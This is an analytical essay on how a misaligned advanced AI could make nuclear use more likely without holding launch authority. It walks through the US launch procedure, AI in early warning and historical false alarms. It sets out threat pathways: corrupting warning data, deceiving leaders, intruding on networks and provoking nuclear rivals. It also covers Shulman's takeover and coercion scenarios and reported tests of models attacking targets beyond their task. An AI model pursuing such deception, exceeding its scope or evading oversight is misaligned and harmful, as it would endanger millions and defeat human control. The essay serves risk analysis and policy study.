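# How a misaligned advanced AI could influence the use of nuclear weapons

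## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI enters it

Very few people may order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president holds launch authority, the legal and practical power to give that order. Everyone else in the system works to warn the president of an attack, lay out options, or carry the order to the crews who would fire. Specialists call these people, together with their sensors, networks and procedures, nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. American planners want NC3 to ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise.

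An artificial intelligence (AI) system could make nuclear use more likely without having the authority to launch, by changing what the people who hold that authority see, believe or fear. Public debate has mostly been about whether a government might give launch authority to a machine, which several of the major nuclear powers have promised not to do. An AI system's influence over the people who decide is more worrying if the system is advanced, meaning a general system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, including planning, hacking and persuasion. It is most worrying if the system is also misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

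A misaligned AI may work extremely well towards an aim that nobody meant it to have, and it may have reason to hide that aim. This makes it different from faulty software, such as a warning system that mistakes reflected sunlight for a missile, where engineers can look for the fault.

### From the first satellite signal to the missile crew

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows the American launch procedure through an imagined Russian first strike. Hays, a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, wrote the study for the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington.

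The first sign of a missile attack would probably be the heat of a rocket plume, detected by infrared satellites. An intercontinental missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes of its flight. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above the horizon, and stations such as Clear Space Force Station in Alaska then track it. Officers want evidence from both satellites and radars before they conclude that an attack is under way, a rule known as dual phenomenology. The radar coverage has gaps, though. Hays points out that the United States has shut down south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves the country more exposed to missiles from the south.

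Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada, then judge whether the signals amount to an attack. During the Cold War the United States deliberately kept the people who assess warnings separate from those who carry out a strike, who now work under US Strategic Command. If the signals look serious, officials hold a series of scripted conference calls, first to weigh the warning data. As the evidence grows stronger, they convene a missile attack conference, which brings in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the command centre at the Pentagon and Strategic Command.

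A military aide stays near the US president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds war plans and secure communications equipment. To order a strike, the president confirms their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit" and chooses a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis. Others on the call can advise, but only the president can order a launch.

The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command then turn the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. They send it by several routes at once, including satellite links and E-6B Mercury aircraft, whose long trailing antennas transmit at frequencies that reach submerged submarines. Strategic Command rehearses the whole chain every year. The latest exercise, Global Thunder 27, began on 22 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B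 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s*.

Crews who receive the launch order check it against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm the order and act on it, and no single person knows enough to complete the procedure alone. Most American weapons also carry an electronic lock, the permissive action link, which prevents arming without the right code. Its designers meant it to slow the process down. A commander can still call back a bomber after it takes off, but nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

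These steps have to fit into the warning time, which by Hays's figures might be as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only a few minutes for a regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missile. How that time divides between the steps is much less certain, and Hays gives no breakdown. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, speaks of presidents having five minutes to pick a plan, but that figure comes from conversation rather than a documented procedure. If it is roughly right, a 15-minute warning leaves ten minutes, and a 30-minute warning 25, for satellite detection, radar confirmation, the conferences, the transmission of the order and the launch itself. Some of these steps could overlap, but with a submarine-launched missile the time could run out before the president picks up the phone.

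Time pressure is this severe only under a policy of launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. A president who plans to do that, perhaps for fear of losing land-based missiles in their silos, has to decide while the only evidence of an attack is sensor data. A president who is willing to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards (a ride-out posture) can wait until detonations confirm it. Waiting is tolerable only for a country with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. That ability comes mainly from ballistic missile submarines, which are very hard for an enemy to find. Hays also describes a middle course, in which the president orders the launch after the first detonations but before the attack is over. The US government does not reveal which of these options it would choose,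 and its war plans contain elements of all three.

Less is publicly known about Russia and China. Russia, too, keeps open the option of firing while an attack is in the air. It also inherited Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to allow retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the National Security Council, cites it in the ChinaTalk interview as a sign that the issue of automation in nuclear command is not new. China has promised since its first test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and it has traditionally planned to retaliate after an attack rather than during one, so its leaders have had less need to decide within minutes. It is unclear whether this approach will last as China's arsenal grows towards the size of the American and Russian ones.

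### What AI does in nuclear forces now

Automation in nuclear warning dates back to the 1950s, when the United States began to build SAGE, an air defence network in which large computers processed radar data. By the 1970s, American warning satellites were automatically distinguishing missile plumes from background clutter.

This history helps to explain why experts disagree about whether AI is already part of NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that some 30 specialists at a February 2025 workshop broadly agreed that AI was already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing.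 They were counting "classic" AI, which is software that follows rules a programmer has written. Shanahan's statement can be true only of newer systems that learn from data.

The claim looks too strong even for those systems. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions, and that he saw opportunities to bring them into the "nuclear systems architecture". Shanahan himself quotes from this testimony. Hays says more carefully, and probably correctly, that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

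The public record is fullest on early warning. Rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory, and human operators check the result. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) also describes Pathfinder, a NORAD program that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Before Pathfinder, the data sat in separate systems and nobody at NORAD could see all of it together. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. By September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, had announced plans for a tool to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find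 connections that analysts might miss. These are sensible aims, but pursuing them means that more and more of what a commander knows will have passed through a single piece of software.

Almost nobody worries about using AI for maintenance. Programs learn from past breakdowns to predict which part is likely to fail next, and a technician can check the prediction without time pressure. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop placed this use, along with logistics, among the low risks.

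Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts who wrote an early assessment of AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that AI is also entering the cyber defence of NC3. They added that nuclear uses in general were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, where planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work come first. Cyber defence may be a harmless support task for an ordinary program, but it would put a misaligned AI in an unusually good position, because a program that guards a network has to read its traffic and may have the power to change its settings. Hays describes similar AI tools, which would detect a disruption in nuclear communications, reroute the messages and repair the damage on their own.

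The most disagreement is about decision support, which is software that summarises information, estimates probabilities or proposes options for commanders. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, argues in the ChinaTalk interview that AI has to be present throughout NC3 because it will greatly improve warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Hays adds that clearer warning data could leave time for longer conferences with more people on the line. Some workshop participants expected the reverse, because faster analysis may make leaders feel that they should decide sooner, which would speed up a conflict. The Federation of American Scientists observes that nobody has tested AI against other ways to gain time for a decision, such as a change of doctrine. This last point seems the strongest, since a government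 that is short of time can stop planning to launch on warning without any new software.

The workshop participants could not tell whether the United States was considering generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, for nuclear purposes. They knew of no agreed American guidance for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, a network with more than 200 separate acquisition programmes. The directives on how the military certifies NC3 equipment are classified. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, which limits how far AI can be added in practice. Vaddi calls the integration of AI into each country's military a well-kept secret. This secrecy is itself dangerous, because a government that cannot see what its rival has done may assume the worst, for instance that the rival has connected its warning sensors to an automated launch system.

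Almost all of this discussion concerns narrow tools. Mishra and Reiner deliberately leave general AI out of their survey, which was reasonable for a primer on existing systems. But more general systems are spreading quickly just outside the nuclear enterprise. More than 1.3 million US defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. Shanahan considers such models a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests. An analyst may use one for an ordinary assessment, a second office may build on that assessment, and the president's advisers may never learn that AI contributed to it.

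### Control of the weapons and influence on the people

To fire a weapon on its own, an AI would have to issue an order that crews accept as genuine and overcome the two-person rule and the locks on the weapons. These safeguards are meant to stop orders that did not come from the president. They do not test whether the president had good reasons for giving an order. If a false warning or a forged report convinces the president that an attack is under way and the president orders a launch, the order is still valid and the crews are supposed to carry it out. An AI that manipulates people or the information they rely on would therefore not have to defeat any of these safeguards.

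A recent incident suggests how little access an AI needs to influence a military decision. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* (Hindustan Times, 2026), an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had combined public material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials went back to the underlying information and found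 the mistake.

The account rests on unnamed sources, the Pentagon has not commented, and the claim that the episode almost started a war is one source's opinion. Nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot was misaligned. It made an error, an analyst passed the error on, and a human check caught it late. But even though the chatbot had no authority over ships, aircraft or weapons, its output set in motion a military operation against a nuclear power. A misaligned system could have caused the same operation by deliberately producing the same output.

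Here, "pathway" means a series of steps by which an AI without launch authority could make nuclear use more likely. Four pathways matter, and they affect the launch sequence at different points.

A misaligned AI could cause a false warning at the start of this process by corrupting the sensor data, or the software that merges and displays it, so that officers see an attack that is not happening. Much of the danger comes from how little time there is to decide, since the president may have to act before anyone finds the error.

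An AI can deceive or steer leaders at any stage, including the weeks before a crisis. It might forge a recording of a foreign leader, impersonate an official, or serve as a trusted adviser and slant its summaries and options. Governments already worry about human adversaries who use cruder versions of these tactics. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, warned in August 2026 of deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns aimed at narrowing political leaders' choices, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026).

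Network intrusion targets the links that join sensors, leaders and crews. An intruder could do harm without forging a launch order, which the safeguards at the receiving end make very hard. If communications with the missile forces begin to fail during a crisis, leaders may conclude that an enemy is preparing to strike and that they will soon lose the ability to respond. The overlap between nuclear and conventional systems increases this risk. The American satellites that would carry nuclear orders mostly carry conventional traffic, as Hays notes, so interference with ordinary military messages could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

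An AI could provoke nuclear rivals without interacting with any nuclear system. It could start or inflame a conflict between two nuclear powers, for example through a cyberattack that one blames on the other or a false report like the one about the Chinese ship. The two governments could then escalate to nuclear war themselves, and any missile launches that satellites and radars detected would be real.

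## What a misaligned AI could seek from nuclear weapons and what it would need

An AI would deliberately follow one of these pathways only if a nuclear crisis or war served its own aims. Such an aim is hard to identify, because a large nuclear war would destroy much of what an AI needs to run. Much of the research on AI and nuclear weapons does not address this difficulty, because it treats AI as a tool and studies the danger from governments that use or fear it.

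### From AI as a tool to AI with its own aims

Geist and Lohn (2018) argued that an AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without controlling any weapons. Their paper for the American research organisation RAND, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, followed three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. Each workshop had 15 to 19 participants from nuclear security, AI research and government, and RAND asked them to look ahead to 2040.

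Much of the discussion was about software that finds missile launchers. A country that could locate all of its enemy's nuclear weapons could destroy them in a first strike and escape retaliation. Even if the software doesn't work, an enemy who believes it does may build new weapons or adopt a riskier posture. Geist and Lohn suggest that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. The workshop participants disagreed about whether anyone could build effective tracking software. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought that AI could track an enemy's launchers. Another, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought that the enemy could fool the software. Fox News' *Doomsday AI machines could lead to nuclear war, think tank paper warns* quotes the argument that AI gives leaders "itchier trigger fingers" and so makes war more likely while humans are still nominally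 in control.

Geist and Lohn say little about AI that escapes human control. They mention superintelligence, AI whose abilities people could neither understand nor control, but set it aside as an extreme case that would "either save or destroy humanity in the process". They are more interested in AI that is powerful but fallible. Many of their experts feared that an enemy might hack such a system, corrupt its training data or manipulate its inputs. A misaligned AI would create much the same problem without an enemy, because the deception would come from the system itself.

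In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) compare nuclear risk with the risks from other military uses of AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event, or a directly connected series of events, that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They consider autonomous weapons unlikely to reach that threshold soon, given their cost and the number countries could produce. They are much more worried about the combination of AI and nuclear weapons, and they outline six hypothetical scenarios in which AI could lead to nuclear escalation. General AI is not their main subject, but they warn that it could be especially dangerous in military hands.

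In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed how useful weapons of mass destruction would be to misaligned AI systems. The systems he imagines are far more capable than any that existed at the time, cooperate with one another, and have secretly taken over the computers that people use to monitor them. Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day he was asked, which is a personal judgement.

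### What an AI might gain

A misaligned AI might seek nuclear weapons to coerce governments. A government that discovers such an AI can destroy the data centres it runs on. Shulman argued that an AI able to kill most of the country's population could deter the government from doing this, much as nuclear powers deter one another. Patel objected that a government would rather accept terrible losses than surrender to an AI. Shulman replied that its leaders would be choosing between certain death now and an offer of good treatment that might be honest. He thought the threat could hold off many countermeasures, but did not think it would be enough to take over the world.

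Shulman mainly had biological weapons in mind, because they need far less equipment than nuclear ones. Nuclear blackmail would be harder. Safeguards on the weapons make it very difficult for an AI to threaten to launch them itself, so it would have to threaten to trick someone else into launching. Making that threat believable would tend to weaken it, because the AI would probably have to show that it can corrupt a country's warning data, and a government that had seen this would have good reason to distrust the next warning.

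A second motive is to remove opponents, such as a government that could shut the AI down. Shulman suggests that the AI could find a human partner. It might offer advanced technology to a country that is behind in the AI race, in return for data centres and protection. The offer could include help finding an enemy's submarines and truck-mounted missiles, so that the partner could strike first without much fear of retaliation. The partner's leaders would decide to go to war, so the AI would not need launch authority.

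Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman answered that each government would worry that another might accept. He compared the AI to the Spanish conquistadors, who overthrew the Aztec empire with an army made up overwhelmingly of local allies and later subjugated those allies too. The part of this argument about submarines and missiles does not depend on misalignment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary military intelligence systems, arguing that if AI makes nuclear weapons easier to find, every nuclear power has to assume that it could lose its arsenal to a first strike.

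An AI could also benefit from a crisis that never becomes a war. Shulman argues that a government with a long lead over its rivals can hold back from building armed forces run by AI, while a government in a close race may decide that it cannot. He does not say so, but this implies that an AI seeking more computing power or military authority would have a reason to keep rival governments afraid of each other. A crisis would also protect the AI, because officials would have less time to check what it was doing and would be reluctant to switch off a system they relied on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the race by itself could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt governments to delegate launch decisions to AI. A misaligned AI would only have to encourage changes that governments were already making, but it could not be sure of stopping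 the crisis before someone used a nuclear weapon.

The least dramatic thing a misaligned AI could seek is a high rating. Developers train AI systems by rewarding outputs that people or automated checks rate highly, and Shulman remarks that AI systems are good at getting five-star ratings from humans. Maas and colleagues note that machine-learning systems often reach their stated goals in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways. If a military trains an AI to summarise intelligence, and officers give higher ratings to summaries that sound certain, the AI may learn to leave out doubts. In a crisis, a commander could then read that an enemy is preparing to launch when the evidence is ambiguous.

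This last motive involves no plan about nuclear weapons, and it has a loose precedent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

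### Whether an AI could afford a nuclear war

The main objection to all this is that an AI would be destroying what it needs to operate. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, their chips come from long and fragile supply chains, and people keep all of it running. Even a very capable AI would probably not last long after an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

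The objection applies most strongly to a patient AI with long-term aims. Shulman himself expects that a misaligned AI would stay hidden if it could, because people who received "happy reports" about its behaviour would keep building data centres and robots for it. An AI in that position would have a lot to lose from a nuclear war and might even try to prevent one.

Shulman also describes how the objection could fail. He thinks mutually assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that has restrained nuclear states since the Cold War, might have much less effect on a misaligned AI. Developers constantly create and discard copies of a model during training, so the aims that emerge probably do not depend on the survival of any one copy. If a few copies survived a war in remote places, with enough equipment to make more, they could gradually rebuild an industrial economy. Shulman calls such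 a stockpile a "seed". Once an AI had several seeds, it could start a war that destroyed everything else and still achieve its aims.

Nobody knows how to build a seed, and Shulman calls it "a very extreme technological demand". With present technology the equipment would have to be enormous, because semiconductor factories rely on suppliers all over the world. A large model can be stored on hard disks, but running it takes many specialised chips, and big data centres are easy to find and destroy. An AI might also be indifferent to losing one copy of itself but not to losing all of them. So an AI that cares about the distant future and has no seeds should still fear nuclear war. If seeds ever became practical, governments would have no tested way to deter their owner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that the superpowers spent decades developing concepts and procedures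 to manage nuclear risk, and that there is no equivalent for AI more advanced than people.

But the objection can fail even without such technology, because it assumes that the AI looks far enough ahead to care about its power supply. An AI that distorts a report to earn a better score may care only about the score, in which case the prospect of a ruined data centre next week would give it no reason to be accurate today.

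It also assumes that the AI has time to wait. Shulman suggests that some AI systems might act early because they expect newer models to replace them, or because people might discover them. An AI that expects its developers to delete it within days has less to lose from a dangerous gamble than one that expects to be running for decades.

A nuclear war might also be small enough to leave most data centres standing. In one scenario that RAND gave its 2017 workshops, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons and succeeds in making an invading Indian force withdraw. An AI running in Virginia could survive that war with its power supply intact. It would be worse off in another scenario, in which a collapsing North Korea attacks South Korea, Japan and China, because much of the world's chip industry is in that region.

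Finally, an AI could misjudge a crisis, as human leaders have done. An AI that stood to gain from tension between two nuclear powers, but to lose from a war between them, might raise the tension too far. On balance, a far-sighted AI would be unlikely to start an all-out nuclear war deliberately while it still depended on people. That dependence would be much less likely to keep a short-sighted, desperate or mistaken AI from causing one.

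### RAND's extinction study and its critics

In 2025 RAND returned to the subject with *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, then tried to disprove this. They examined how an AI might use nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and asked whether it could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation did not count.

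Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that even an AI able to launch all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone. People are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. Even if the AI aimed the warheads at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The survivors might be able to rebuild the population. By contrast, the team could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases, and it thought that mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

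According to the study, an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: acquire extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintain it were gone. The fourth requirement raises the dependence objection again. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as saying of the disease scenario that the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

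RAND also considered three ways AI might bring about nuclear use. A government could deliberately give AI a role in the chain of decisions. An AI could deceive the people in that chain, either with political messages that make a strike seem necessary or with manipulated technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons at some future time when safeguards were weak. These are alternatives, but The Sociable presents them as conditions an AI would have to meet together, which makes the danger look smaller than it is. In its headline finding, RAND found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons. This is a much weaker claim than that AI could not cause a nuclear war.

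The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that extinction was the wrong test, because an AI that wanted power would only need to break people's ability to resist. Once in control, it could do as it liked with the survivors. The group cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. It also pointed out that the RAND study rates deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and dismisses them as extinction threats only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

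The Rotterdam comparison makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and an AI without soldiers or robots would have nobody to accept a surrender or enforce it. A commenter on the reply defended RAND on different grounds, saying that the team deliberately chose a narrow question and never tried to reassure anyone about nuclear war. That defense is fair, but the critics are right that a government can learn very little from the study's answer about whether to worry. Maas and colleagues set their threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths, and a nuclear war could kill many times that number without coming near RAND's threshold.

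An AI would not need all four capabilities on RAND's list to make nuclear use more likely. It would not need extinction as an objective or the ability to outlive its human maintainers. It might not need control of any physical system either, since the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo had no such control. An AI that works through human decisions would still need the ability to persuade or deceive people, but even that matters less if those people already trust the software.

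### How often present systems exceed their instructions

Whether any current AI would act on motives like these is a separate question from whether it could. Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, in a fully simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a cyberattack on targets outside its assigned task without being asked to. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

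OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity were off during the tests, so the results do not show how often the public version would behave this way. Because AISI counted completed attacks, the difference between the two models could reflect greater skill, greater willingness, or both. Some recent models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so the rate outside a simulation could be higher or lower. Overstepping a task to complete it also falls well short of seeking power over governments. The behaviour looks closest to the scoring motive, in which the system pursues an assigned goal by means that nobody approved.

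OpenAI has had similar trouble with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 it shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision shows that a developer can catch this behaviour before release, but it also suggests that OpenAI had not yet found a dependable way to train the behaviour out of its most advanced systems.

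The International AI Safety Report defines "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). The report's 2026 edition judged that today's systems are not capable of causing this, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios explains that AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting attempts to shut it down. The safety report came out before GPT-6 Astra, but AISI's result does not overturn its judgement, because an unrequested attack inside a simulation demonstrates a worrying tendency but leaves most of these abilities untested.

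Shulman gives another reason for cautious optimism. A misaligned AI that wanted to conspire against people would have to keep producing work that those people rated highly, including work designed to expose conspiracies. He told Patel that no human coup had faced this difficulty. He hopes that harmful aims will appear while systems are still too weak to hide them. The AISI and OpenAI tests are partly consistent with this hope, because the testers saw the behaviour in both cases.

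Most nuclear pathways, though, do not require loss of control in this sense. An AI could give military staff a false assessment while its developer could still switch it off, and the developer would have no reason to do so until someone noticed the error. Access may not be much of an obstacle either. Barrett and colleagues distinguish between an AI that spreads through critical systems to pursue its own goals and one that people deliberately install in such a system and then lose control of. Their examples of the second case include nuclear command, where the AI would not need to break in because a government had already installed it.

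## What past false alarms show about corrupted warning data

There is no public record of an AI corrupting nuclear warning data. The closest evidence comes from accidents in which stray echoes, a broken chip or a training exercise made it look as if missiles were coming. American, Soviet and Russian officers have faced such alarms, and people recognised each one as false before anyone fired a weapon. The five best-known cases are below.

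| Date | Source of the error | What the system showed | How far the alert went | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | A massive missile attack from the Soviet Union | NORAD and American bomber bases | Minutes | The objects had no launch or impact points |
| 9 November 1979 | Exercise data in NORAD's live computers | A full-scale attack, with over 200 submarine-launched missiles | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Six to eight minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
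| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip in a communications device | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Bomber crews started their engines; one airborne command post took off | 33 minutes | Sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Five American missiles | The Soviet satellite warning centre | Minutes | The duty officer judged the alarm false |
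| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | What could be the start of an American attack | President Yeltsin activated his nuclear command system | Minutes | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

### Real objects mistaken for missiles

In 1960, the new American radar at Thule in Greenland was part of a chain of stations that planners expected to give at least 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile attack, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. On 5 October, the radar indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). It had detected its own pulses reflected off the moon. Time's *Television Actuals* describes more than a hundred objects on the screens, for which the computers could give no launch point or predicted impact point. NORAD's commander concluded that it was not an attack.

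*BMEWS*, a history of the radar network, adds that the echoes' angles and speeds did not fit a missile either, but that there were so many echoes they overwhelmed the system. Engineers solved the problem with a device called the Moon Gater, which changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half while the moon was in the radar's path. A missile's echo returns in a small fraction of a second, but the moon's takes about two and a half seconds, so it reached the receiver after the frequency had changed.

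Accounts of the reaction vary. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on the runways, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. *BMEWS* claims that staff locked the doors of NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain for several hours. This cannot be right, because the complex only began operating in 1966, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Some of the dramatic details in these accounts were probably added later.

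In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly begin with five missiles. According to press accounts collected by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, an investigation found that a satellite had registered sunlight on cloud tops as a launch. Petrov's superiors praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly and reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. Much of the story rests on Petrov's own interviews, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported a real attack.

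The Norwegian rocket of January 1995 carried instruments to study the northern lights, but on Russian radars it looked like the first phase of an American attack. Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that it had prompted him to activate Russia's mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. This is the only one of the five alarms known to have reached a national leader before it ended. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that warning satellites reassured American and Russian leaders during such crises, since a blank display is evidence that nobody has launched an attack.

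In all three cases the sensors detected something real, and people or software misidentified it. In 1979 and 1980, by contrast, the false data came from the computers between the sensors and the commanders. Those false alarms are more relevant to AI, because a misaligned system would most likely reach warning data through the software that processes it.

### False data inside NORAD's computers

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed an all-out Soviet attack. Staff had been testing the computers with software that simulated one, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that an employee had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody had been able to reproduce the failure.

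Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a secret report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. An officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders but not yet the president. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the satellites had detected no launches, the radars had found no missiles, and both systems were working normally. The officers could check this because some sensors sent data directly to their command posts as well as to NORAD.

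Brown wrote that the conference reached a firm conclusion less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes and adds that the test data were in the live system for three minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

Several retellings describe a larger response. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes, and *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) also describes a full alert of both forces. But Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had increased their alert. He had a reason to sound reassuring, but he also had the records and wrote within two weeks of the event, so his version is more likely to be correct.

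The most famous detail of the 1979 alarm, a night-time call to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, may belong to the alarm of June 1980. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that William Odom, a White House military aide, woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. UPI (2019) also puts the 1979 alarm at 3 a.m., but PBS reports that it began shortly before 9 a.m. at Cheyenne Mountain, which would be late morning in Washington. The June 1980 alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and the numbers on its screens were closer to those Gates remembered.

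In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced that second alarm to a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared messages for other command posts. NORAD constantly sent these messages to check that the lines were working. They had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June, the chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

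Brown's second report to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), describes the effect minute by minute. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles, then quickly 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Four minutes later, the display showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screens stayed normal for the first twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

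NORAD's screens never showed any of this, because the chip changed the numbers after NORAD's computers had finished analysing the data, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending out. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the figures differed between command posts.

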